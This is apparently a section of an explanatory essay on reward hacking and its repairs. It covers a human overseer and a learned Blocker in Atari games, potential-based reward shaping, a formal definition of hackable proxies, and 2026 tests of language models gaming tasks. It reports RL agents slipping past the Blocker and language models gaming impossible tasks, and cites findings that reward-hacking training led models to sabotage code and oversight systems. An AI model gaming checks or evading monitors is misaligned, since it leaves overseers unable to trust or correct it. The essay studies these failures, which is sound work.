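### The overseer in Road Runner

A designer might hope to avoid fixing one flaw after another by having a person block bad behaviour. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* on three Atari games, including *Road Runner*, in which the player is a bird that eats seed and runs away from a coyote.

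According to the list, the agent killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. Saunders and colleagues give a slightly different reason, that dying at the right moment made the agent repeat part of level 1, where it could earn more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

The researchers counted any death on level 1 as a catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, one of them watched a slowed-down game, replaced each fatal move with a safe one and penalized the agent for trying it. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over at full speed.

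The agent died very rarely at first, but after 16 million frames its death rate had risen almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Although the Blocker still stopped the usual trick, the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The researchers think the Blocker failed to detect the danger because this position looked so unlike the others. In preliminary experiments, an agent had got past an earlier Blocker in other ways.

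The researchers took 20 minutes to review the 20,000 training frames, correct mistakes in the labels and retrain the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. That rate is low enough for a video game, but an agent would still die about 1,600 times in another 16 million frames.

In *Pong*, where the only rule was to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen, the Blocker stopped every violation. It even worked on an agent the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden area. The Blocker did better here than in *Road Runner*, apparently because the forbidden area in *Pong* is easy to recognise, while there are many ways to die in *Road Runner*.

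Saunders and colleagues also tested the more obvious repair, a large penalty with no blocking. The agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes, which shows that a penalty can fail to prevent a behaviour even when it is large enough to make that behaviour irrational. In *Pong*, an agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden area stopped getting reminders of why, and so it forgot. Even the agent under the Blocker still tried to enter that area about once every 80 games after it had mastered the game. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both further learning and random choices.

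Human oversight also gets more expensive as failures get rarer. The time a person has to spend is

$$C = t\times\rho\times N$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one situation, $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of situations the person has to view for each catastrophe. In *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to a little over four hours. An agent that had already learned to be careful would raise $\rho$ to about 100,000, and the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

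### Rewards that cancel out

Other repairs remove a whole class of exploits. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that lack the potential-based form mentioned with the Lego arm, $F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$.

To see why this form is safe, add up the extra rewards over a long run, with each later one discounted by another factor of $\gamma$:

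$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr]+\gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every term except the first, $\Phi(s_0)$, appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The agent can't change where it starts, so the shaping adds the same amount to every way of behaving, and the best one stays the best.

The bicycle example on the list shows what happens without this form. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to the list, they rewarded progress towards the goal without punishing movement away from it, and the agent learned to ride in a stable circle.

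Suppose the bicycle's circle is 40 metres from the goal at its nearest point and 60 metres at its farthest, and the agent earns a point for each metre of progress towards the goal. For the potential-based version, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the goal and let $\gamma$ be 1, so that later rewards count in full.

| Part of the circle | Distance from the goal | Reward for progress only | Potential-based reward |
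|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 40 to 50 m | 0 | −10 |
| Second quarter | 50 to 60 m | 0 | −10 |
| Third quarter | 60 to 50 m | 10 | 10 |
| Fourth quarter | 50 to 40 m | 10 | 10 |
| Whole circle | back to 40 m | 20 | 0 |

Riding straight to the goal from 40 metres away earns 40 points under either rule. Under the first rule, the agent can earn as much by riding two circles, and each further circle adds 20 points. Under the second, circling earns nothing. Randløv and Alstrøm evidently found a fix of their own, since they report in their abstract that they solved the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal.

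The soccer robot on the list got a reward for touching the ball, so it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as fast as possible. The designer could reward changes in a potential $\Phi$ that is 1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 1, the robot gains a point when it makes contact and loses it when it breaks contact. Three hundred touches would then earn at most one point, instead of 300 under the old rule.

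The same repair would work for the *StarCraft* agents. If $\Phi$ is the negative of the enemy's total health and shields, an agent earns points for damage and loses them when shields recover, so it gains nothing by waiting for shields to grow back.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment, though a designer who knows the environment well has more freedom in choosing what to add. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour in a given task unchanged.

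Potential-based shaping preserves only the goal the designer started with. OpenAI's boat was trained to maximise the game's score, and no such shaping added to that score would have made it race. The guarantee also applies only to the best possible behaviour, and training may produce something worse, as it probably did with the Lego arm. Only the bicycle and soccer rows of the saved copy mention reward shaping by name, so this repair covers a small part of the list.

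### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A designer who has repaired a reward would like to know whether it is now safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives this question a precise form. A policy $\pi$ is an agent's complete way of behaving, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward it earns. Let $J_1$ measure the true reward and $J_2$ the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies for which

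$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

so that an agent switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would raise the proxy and do worse in truth. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two together more. If the proxy ignores only one room, such as the kitchen, the robot will never prefer a worse set of rooms to a better one, although it may rank them equally.

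That result no longer holds if the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans only the attic, which earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, which earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The worse policy now has the higher proxy reward, so the same pair of rewards has become hackable.

The paper's first theorem shows that this is the general rule. It applies to environments with a finite number of states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current step. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means an agent can shift its action probabilities a little in any direction and stay within the set. Under those conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The paper's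 abstract mentions only the second possibility, which makes the result sound stronger than it is.

If the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, and at least two of them actually behave differently, there is some useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't guarantee this, and neither does requiring the agent to be nearly deterministic.

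The theorem doesn't apply to potential-based shaping because such shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Most of the repairs in this section change the ranking. Krcah's second score, for instance, left out part of what he meant by jumping, as his first had.

The theorem still doesn't show that patching will fail. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if no agent would ever learn the offending policies. The paper describes this definition as strict, and gives the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a policy would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, but nobody needs to worry about it. The paper also says that, in practice, people have usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. But outside the exceptions, a designer has no guarantee that a repaired proxy will stay safe however hard an agent optimises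 it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* therefore recommends limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained policy before deployment.

### What a quick repair needs

Someone has to notice a flaw before it can be fixed, and the list contains only cases where someone did. The accounts suggest that people often noticed because a score was too good to believe. Feldt expected his aircraft problem to take many generations, and he became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. In the GenProg case, a deleted file gave perfect scores to a whole population of broken programs. By contrast, the team suspected nothing about the *StarCraft* agents that ran away until it looked at what they were doing. An exploit that raises the score by a believable amount could easily last longer.

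The harm also has to be reversible, and in nearly all these cases it was. Without oversight, the agents in each of the three Atari games caused more than 10,000 catastrophes, but these did no real harm because they were only game events that Saunders and colleagues had labelled as catastrophes. This reflects where researchers run experiments. Fixing the same flaws in a factory or a hospital would be as easy, but it wouldn't undo the damage.

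With language models, correcting the reward may come too late even if no harm has occurred outside the laboratory. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite studies in which training that rewarded certain hacks also made models behave worse in other situations, for example by sabotaging code or the systems meant to oversee them. Correcting the reward doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Ofria could start again with a fresh population of organisms, but retraining a large model is far more expensive.

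Finally, a repair has to cover more than the exploit that prompted it, and few repairs on the list did. Random ordering would help with any test whose order gives away the answers, but depth cues only help people who judge pictures. Even a repair that looks general may leave the same problem in another form. Dharna and colleagues warn that if the *Pokemon* agent had received descriptions instead of pixels, it might have sought novelty in the descriptions. They advise researchers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

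### Repairs for language models

A user can't change the reward that trained a language model, but can change its instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two such fixes in 2026. The first gave models an honest alternative to gaming when a task was impossible. In the data-entry setting, where the file for one task was empty, they told the model to skip anything it couldn't solve. The rate of gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%.

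In the two coding settings, where one test expected a wrong answer, the model could enter a command to give up without submitting any code, but this helped less. Across all three settings, having a way out greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, while the other models gamed about as often as before or slightly more. The lack of an acceptable way to fail therefore probably caused some of the gaming in these tests, but it did not cause all of it.

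The second repair was to name the exploit and forbid it. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed to begin with. The researchers could write precise instructions because they had built the loopholes themselves. They expect the effect to be smaller in real use, where nobody knows every exploit in advance. Krakovna's argument about 50 loopholes applies to a list of forbidden tricks as well as to a reward function.

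Letting a model think for longer does not help either. Every model the researchers could test this way gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although the margins of error overlapped in three of the six comparisons and the effect varied between settings.

Developers can also intervene during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite examples from 2025 that include giving judge models more detailed marking schemes, using special prompts to affect what a model learns from a flawed task, and patching the environment and the reward each time a new hack appears. The patching shows that at least some developers of reasoning models still close loopholes one at a time.
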